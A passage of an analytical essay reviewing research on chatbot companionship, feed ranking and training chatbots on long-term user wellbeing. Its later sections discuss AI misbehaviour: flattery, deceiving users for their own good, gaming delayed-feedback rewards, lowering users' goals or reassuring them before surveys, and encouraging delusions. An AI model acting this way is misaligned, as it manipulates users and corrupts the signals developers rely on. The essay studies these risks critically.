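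This last step is the weakest part of the paper. The researchers acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, and people who agree to 21 sessions may differ from people who agree to one. The supposed benefit is also suspiciously large. It would mean that discussing government policy with a chatbot improves emotional health more than twice as much as leaving Facebook does.

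The figures themselves suggest a partial explanation. In the long study, the political group did better than the emotional group by 0.09, yet its advantage over its own comparison group was about 0.16 larger. This is possible only if, among people who had a single conversation, those who discussed politics ended up roughly 0.07 lower than those who discussed their feelings. One short chat is unlikely to have caused that a month later, and the difference wasn't significant, so it is probably chance. Averaging the two single-conversation groups would give benefits of roughly 0.13 for politics and 0.04 for emotional topics. (The interval for emotional topics is centred slightly above zero, so the minus sign on its estimate may be a misprint, but this hardly affects the sums.)

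The randomised difference of 0.09 is more trustworthy, and it is a reason not to assume that people benefit from talking to a general chatbot about their troubles. Those who do so every day may dwell on their problems more. But the difference doesn't show that they would have been better off telling no one.

### Other trials

In other experiments too, people felt better at the time but showed little lasting change. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that people felt less lonely straight after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person. This doesn't conflict with the month-long trial, because an activity can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely in general. Temporary relief is still useful, just as dinner is useful even though people are hungry again the next day. Unlike dinner,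 though, time with friends can also lead to more friends.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano tested for lasting effects by having people either use a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, but the experiment had too few participants (183) to detect effects as small as those of leaving Facebook or Instagram.

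MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial with ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to different ways of using it over four weeks, such as by text or voice and on personal or impersonal topics. The assigned conditions made little consistent difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This second finding, which attracted a lot of attention, is a correlation, because participants decided for themselves how long to use the chatbot. People having a lonely month may have used it more because they had more time and more reason to talk.

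Chatbots can help people more when their makers aim at a specific improvement. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders a chatbot built for treatment, and their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Being on a waiting list can be discouraging, so the comparison probably overstates the chatbot's benefit. Still, the result suggests that the lack of benefit in the other trials may have more to do with what those chatbots were built for than with the limits of conversation with an AI.

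### Surveys of people who already use companions

Most people in these trials hadn't sought out an AI companion, whereas surveys can reach people who have. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues, published that August in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The study found that Character.AI users with small social networks who went to chatbots for emotional support had lower wellbeing. Stanford (2026) reports that the study surveyed 1,131 people and quotes Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran it: "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI".

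The survey doesn't establish that. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are lonely, and that 60% of the lonely users and 20% of the others go to it for emotional support. Then 43% of the people seeking support are lonely, compared with 11% of the rest, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. The month-long trial gives some reason to expect such a pattern. Participants who began with worse social health found the AI less engaging than others did, but ended up more interested in AI companionship.

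Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company later, and people who did so tended to become lonelier. This is somewhat better evidence than a single survey because following the same people over time shows what came first. But a divorce or a move to a new city could both lead someone to try a chatbot and make them lonelier over the same months.

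Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to deal with this by comparing Reddit users who took up companions such as Replika with similar users who did not. Companion users wrote more about their emotions and about other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. People who have begun to talk about their feelings may write about loneliness more often without being lonelier, so their posts are an uncertain guide to how they are doing.

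News coverage has sometimes overstated this evidence. According to a photo caption in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a growing body of research indicates that chatbots increase loneliness. The headline's claim that they won't cure it is closer to what the trials found. The surveys don't yet justify telling a lonely person that her chatbot is making her worse. But short trials of ordinary adults could miss harm that takes a year to develop or affects only isolated people, so the surveys are a good reason to run longer trials with people who are already lonely.

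### Dependence and self-reported addiction

Researchers often measure dependence on chatbots by asking people about it. The MIT and OpenAI trial used questionnaires on emotional dependence and on problematic use, such as craving the chatbot and neglecting other activities. Heavier users scored higher on both. But people can mistake a habit for an addiction, as they can with Instagram, and a scale that asks about frequent use will partly measure how much people use the chatbot.

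Kirk and colleagues qualify the comparison with drugs. Larger doses of an addictive drug generally produce more dependence, but their most relationship-seeking AI produced less attachment than a moderately friendly one. Addicted people also continue despite clear harm, whereas the trial found no benefit and no clear harm. They think the more likely danger for most people is that conversations with AI take time away from better activities, though they note reports of much more serious harm to some vulnerable users.

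The trial didn't measure what people would otherwise have done with those minutes. At five to ten minutes a day, the chatbot may have displaced very little. The risk of displacing other activities is greater for someone who talks to a companion for three hours every evening, but an ethics committee probably wouldn't let researchers assign people to do that. Researchers could instead recruit people who already do, and offer a random half of them the daily limits or the payments for cutting back that Allcott and colleagues used for social media. If these people readily set limits, kept to them and then saw more of their friends, they would have been using the chatbot more than they wanted to. If they turned the limits down and felt worse when paid to cut back, the chatbot would probably have been doing them some good.

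## Feeds and chatbots designed for what users endorse on reflection

Daily limits help people use a feed or chatbot less, but they don't change the product itself. A company could instead change what the product is optimised for, so that it offers things people are still glad of later. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but have tested most of them only on simulated users or old ratings. In the main trial with real people, the researchers chose what to optimise for.

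### Learning from when people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose judging a video by when its viewers return to the site. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they divide the user into an impulsive side and a deliberate side, either of which can bring her back. They assume that a video's impulsive pull fades quickly, while its usefulness to her keeps bringing her back for a long time. A model fitted to the timing of people's visits can then estimate the strength of both effects for each kind of video.

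Suppose a gossip clip leads to 0.22 extra visits within a day and 0.03 after that, while a history programme leads to 0.05 within a day and 0.95 over the following weeks. A company that counted only visits within a day would prefer the clip by about four to one, but if it modelled the whole pattern of return visits, it would prefer the programme by about the same margin.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a company can separate the two effects if people behave as the model assumes, and they tested the method on synthetic data. Its weak point is the assumption that impulses fade, because habits can last for weeks, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment. The flattering version of GPT-4o also brought users back more often. A method that treats whatever keeps bringing people back as valuable would score both habitual phone use and the flattering model highly.

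A recommender can also learn from the gap between what people choose and how they rate it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates how much an item enriches people from how much it tempts them. If a woman gives gossip clips two stars but picks them whenever they appear, temptation probably explains the choice. The method requires honest ratings but no assumption about how quickly impulses fade.

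A company may also serve people badly because it never finds out what they would love. In one model, most users prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones, and the company learns each user's preference only from what they choose. A heuristic called PEAR begins by showing everyone a mixture of both.

For example, suppose a film service has 80 users who like popular films and 20 who prefer obscure ones. If it shows only popular films, everyone watches one on 70% of evenings, for a total of 3,500 viewings over 50 evenings. The 20 would watch obscure films just as often, so a service that optimises only for viewings has no reason to try them. But each viewing of a popular film is worth 1 to anyone, while each viewing of an obscure film is worth 4 to its fans. If the service instead shows everyone a mixture for the first five evenings, during which the 80 watch on only 60% of evenings,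 and then gives each group what it likes, viewings fall by about 1%, to 3,460. Their total worth rises by 59%, from 3,500 to 5,560.

The longer people stay, the less those five evenings matter, so in the model the heuristic is nearly optimal for both users and engagement when the company cares enough about the future. The evidence is theoretical and numerical. PEAR also doesn't measure how much people enjoy anything. It helps if minority tastes are especially valuable to the people who have them. That is plausible for chamber music, but a minority taste for gambling games could produce the same choices.

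### When to suggest a break

Many apps let people set reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when a company should suggest a break itself. In their model, good recommendations make a person visit more often, frequent use reduces her interest, and it recovers while she rests. The equations come from ecology, where they describe how predators multiply until they have eaten too many of their prey.

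Let p be the share of visits at which the app suggests a break instead of an item. In the long run, the rate of visits settles at

(γ/δ) × 1/(1 − p) × (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)),

or at zero if this is negative. Here α is how fast visiting declines if nothing encourages it, β is how strongly recommendations encourage it, γ is how fast interest recovers, and δ is how fast use wears it down. The rate is highest at p = 1 − 2α/β, or with no breaks at all if α/β is above 0.5.

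In the table, γ/δ is 1. The last two columns follow from the same equations, because a visit where the app suggests a break is a visit without an item.

| α/β | Best share of breaks | Visits, without → with breaks | Items, without → with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (very keen user) | 60% | 0.8 → 1.25 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.6 → 0.625 | 0.6 → 0.5 |
| 0.6 (less keen user) | None | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.4 |

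The keenest user opens the app 56% more often but sees 38% fewer items, because the app turns her away more than half the time. She might be glad to watch less, but she also checks more, and Wadsley and Ihssen found that frequent checking goes with stronger urges to use social media.

To test their method, Saig and Rosenfeld simulated users whose tastes were based on a million real film ratings. The learned breaks raised long-term engagement by about 6%, close to what a system with perfect knowledge of the simulated users could achieve. A fixed rule that imposed breaks slightly too early did worse than having no breaks. The simulated users' behaviour closely matched the model's assumptions, so the test shows that the method can find the right breaks if people get tired in that way, but not whether they do.

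Saig and Rosenfeld also assume that long-term engagement and wellbeing are closely connected, and their system suggests a break only when it predicts the break will make the user come back more. That would suit someone who wants to keep enjoying the app, but someone who wants to open it less needs a limit that applies even when the company loses visits.

### Feeds that take written requests

A more direct method is to let people type what they want, as Sora did. A language model can then check each post against a request such as "fewer arguments, more about gardening". *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a related system in which people re-rank their feeds by any of 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

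Having a large model judge every item for every request would be slow and expensive. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), the large model judges a sample of items and requests in advance, and a faster model learns to imitate it. The recommender then adds the faster model's prediction to its usual signals. Offline tests on film ratings suggested that requests changed the recommendations as intended. In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for film fans, people felt more in control and were more satisfied with the recommendations than when they used ordinary controls.

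The result gives the hopeful claim modest support, but nineteen people is very few, and people can be pleased with a list of films without being glad to have watched them. If the company gives the request little weight, the feed will follow it only where doing so reduces engagement only slightly.

The language model can also misclassify posts. For a field trial described below, researchers planned to use a classifier for nuance in posts and comments, but dropped it because it mostly detected long comments. With it, a person who asked for nuance could have got a feed full of long comments, and might not have known why. The researchers also dropped classifiers for profanity and flirtation that flagged too many constructive posts.

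An AI agent that works for the user could in principle do this ranking without the company's help. The same trial used a browser extension that took the posts a platform had sent, rearranged them on the researchers' server and passed them on. But the extension worked only on desktop computers and was mostly limited to the few dozen posts the platform had already selected for engagement.

### A six-month trial on three platforms

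Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used that extension to change what 9,386 American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- one that moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
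- one that did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like
- one that replaced political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one that replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both sides to find valuable
- one that added news from 95 credible sources, matched to each person's interests

Everyone's feed took the same extra half-second to load, so that people couldn't tell from the delay whether theirs had changed.

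| Outcome, all five feeds combined | Change compared with usual feeds |
|---|---|
| Index of hostility between parties | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards own and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Trust in people generally | +1.7 points out of 100 |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |

The fall in the warmth gap would reverse about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested a similar extension on X, which Stray and colleagues report reduced the gap by 2.1 points after ten days. This makes their own result more credible, though part of the fall in their trial came from people feeling cooler towards their own party.

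The researchers measured wellbeing by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, well rested and interested in their daily lives. The lack of an effect is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests, because only 3,739 people answered the last survey. If they were divided between the groups like the full sample, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.07 standard deviations, so it could miss a gain as large as the 0.06 from leaving Facebook. The researchers also had people's earlier answers, which narrows the margin, but they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

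The individual feeds are even harder to judge. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, written before the trial, gave a target of about 1,500 people in each group to detect effects of 0.1 standard deviations. Each alternative feed probably had fewer than 600 respondents in the last survey.

These feeds were unlikely to make people much happier. Four of the five were meant to reduce polarisation and the other to inform people, and none ranked posts by what each participant wanted from social media. The trial therefore doesn't test the hopeful claim directly, but it does show that a feed can be somewhat better for society without being better for the person reading it.

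Two of the feeds measurably worsened people's experiences on the platforms. Adding news lowered the experience index by 0.068 standard deviations, and challenging stereotypes lowered it by 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that news is often upsetting, that people dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that these feeds may have crowded out posts from accounts people followed. The feed that promoted compassionate posts and demoted outrage reduced party hostility by 0.042, about as much as adding news did, and did not significantly worsen people's experiences. It looks like the best of the five for users, although the differences between feeds are uncertain.

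### Judging a conversation weeks later

Proposals for chatbots concern what developers should reward in training. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode trained and tested for its long-term effects on the user. They would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding and summarising, where a user can tell straight away whether an answer is good, but are concerned with advice about relationships, habits and hard decisions. They cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but their wellbeing didn't improve.

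In this mode, the provider would ask people days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision, had made progress towards their goals or saw their situation more clearly. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a person who may not be interested in them. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer and may be right on any one evening, but repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth.

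They describe three ways to train on such outcomes, from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Reward single answers for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features really lead to better outcomes.
2. Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out, and use its forecasts to reward each answer.
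3. Collect follow-up reports on whole conversations, and train the chatbot to prefer the kind that people regretted less.

OpenAI promises to value long-term satisfaction, but a rating given months later doesn't show which answers led to it. The second method addresses this problem. One way to use the forecasts is to reward each answer by how much it changes them. Suppose the model first forecasts that a woman will rate the outcome of a conversation 5 out of 10. The forecast falls to 4 after the chatbot's first answer and rises to 7 after its second, and a month later she gives it 6. The rewards are −1, +3 and, when her rating arrives, −1. They add up to 1, which is her final rating minus the first forecast. This total is the same however the forecasts move in between, so making a conversation look promising halfway through doesn't increase the chatbot's total reward.

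This protection disappears if she never answers. If the company then leaves the last forecast in place, the chatbot's total reward is 2, instead of the 1 it would have received if she had replied. Across thousands of people who don't respond, training would favour conversations that produce high forecasts, whatever happened afterwards.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, go further and reject human preferences as the main target. They want developers to train AI for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. They would judge an AI's advice on a business plan by whether the business survives, whether or not the owner liked the advice. They would still leave a wide range of reasonable disagreements to users. Most of their paper concerns moral and political values, such as tolerance of bribery, but they also cite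 late-night videos and passive scrolling as cases where people's choices don't show what they value.

Kazeev and Phan's most useful point here is that an AI judged by outcomes may learn to deceive people for their own good, a danger they call "the paternalism loophole". For example, it may make an exaggerated promise to get someone to train for a marathon. Suppose an honest answer leads to an outcome worth 6 points and an exaggerated one to an outcome worth 8. If the developers subtract 1 point for dishonesty, the exaggerated answer still scores higher, by 7 to 6. Kazeev and Phan therefore want honesty to be a fixed limit that no benefit can outweigh. This seems right for a system that advises millions of people, since they would have no reason to believe its encouragement once they knew how it chose its words.

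### How these measures could fail

Kazeev and Phan say that an outcome, unlike a human rater, "cannot be flattered". This is true of outcomes such as whether a business survives, but regret and satisfaction are measured by what people report, and a chatbot can influence those reports. In entertainment, the user's experience is a large part of the outcome, and there is often nothing else to check.

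People tend to report the tastes they would like to have. Asking them later reduces this bias a little, because someone who requested documentaries has by then watched a few. But she may still report less regret about a dull documentary than about a funny video because the documentary seems more respectable. Her answers deserve more trust if she keeps her request when she can quietly change it, and goes on choosing documentaries on other services.

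Delayed surveys also lose people. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 (22%) answered the last. Shorter surveys might keep more of them, but would measure less. The trial's *Dependent Variables* page says the team couldn't measure everything they wanted because people will answer only so many questions.

Losing people matters most when the product itself drives them away. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each have 1,000 users. In the first, 700 are glad they used it, 300 regret it, and everyone stays. In the second, 600 are glad and 400 regret it, but 300 of those 400 leave before the survey. If everyone who remains answers, the first version scores 70% and the second scores 86%. A company that trained on these scores would prefer the version that harmed more people, because most of those people left before they could be surveyed. Stray and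 colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference in how many people each feed lost. A company would have to make the same check and count the people who left.

A system can also learn to raise its survey scores without helping users more. A chatbot trained to increase reported progress towards goals could do so by suggesting easier goals. A woman who wants to write a novel might agree to aim for a page a week, succeed every week and report excellent progress, even though a demanding friend would have got her to finish a draft. A chatbot trained to reduce reported regret could reassure users about their decisions shortly before they are surveyed.

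Anderson and colleagues suggest first using follow-up answers to evaluate chatbots, and training on those answers only once researchers have validated them. Keeping some measures out of training permanently would also help. For example, a provider could train on reported regret and check whether volunteers' sleep or time with friends improved as well. That check would require sensitive information about people's lives, so participants would have to opt in, and people who volunteer differ from other users.

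Even when people report their regrets accurately, they report only their own. A man who never apologised to his brother may have no regrets even if his brother has many. Anderson and colleagues therefore want the training to set limits on harm to others as well.

### Choosing the mode and overruling it

An AI that tries to improve people's lives needs some idea of what improvement is, and a company has no obvious right to impose one. Anderson and colleagues reply that people would choose the mode themselves and pick a role for the AI. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the AI disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing the evidence or the user's stated goals. The user can overrule it or switch modes at any time.

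This answers most of the objection, because a person who has asked for a coach has little reason to complain about being challenged. Anderson and colleagues admit that some paternalism remains, because a company can still steer people by choosing the defaults and how it describes each mode. If it called one mode "standard" and the other "tough love", few people would pick the second.

The freedom to overrule the AI at any time is less clearly good. It matters when the user and the AI disagree, because the AI may be wrong and the user knows more about her own life. But a user who asked at seven to stop at eleven may lift the limit at eleven because she has been drawn in. A wellbeing mode could let users choose in advance whether they can lift their limits immediately or only from the next day, as in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment.

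An opt-in wellbeing mode would also miss some of the people who most need help. Anderson and colleagues describe users who became convinced of delusions over days of conversation with a chatbot that encouraged them. They want the wellbeing mode to watch for warning signs such as lost sleep, growing distress and repeated requests for reassurance. But a person with a delusion is unlikely to switch on a mode that would question it. Any protection for such people would have to be part of the ordinary mode. Because users wouldn't have chosen this protection, it would need another justification, such as the severity of the harm, and it should probably interfere much less than a coach would.

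### What companies would lose

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the alternative feeds cut the time people actively spent on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but raised it on X by 19. Stray and colleagues conclude that economic considerations don't rule out healthier algorithms. That is a fair conclusion about time spent, but they didn't measure revenue, and the extension couldn't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

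In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had pushed infuriating content so far that people found the altered feeds a relief and stayed longer. If so, the feed of political posts that both parties were expected to value should also have been a relief, but it significantly reduced time on X. Stafford quotes Stray as saying that the team doesn't know why the platforms differed.

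Other changes that users would endorse could cost a company more. The five feeds rearranged what people saw but did nothing to help them stop. The time limits in the phone experiment cut use by 22 minutes a day, about 60 times the drop in Facebook use in the ranking trial. For a business that sells advertising, letting people leave when they meant to is probably the expensive part of respecting their considered wishes.

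Subscriptions change this calculation because a chatbot company that charges a fixed monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and has to pay for the computing. It still needs people to renew, though, and OpenAI's goal of raising daily use shows that a company with millions of subscribers can still pursue frequent visits. A wellbeing mode would lose the company money if the people who chose it came back less often and then cancelled, but would earn it money if they stayed because the advice had turned out well. Anderson and colleagues report no trial of their proposal, so it is unclear which would happen.
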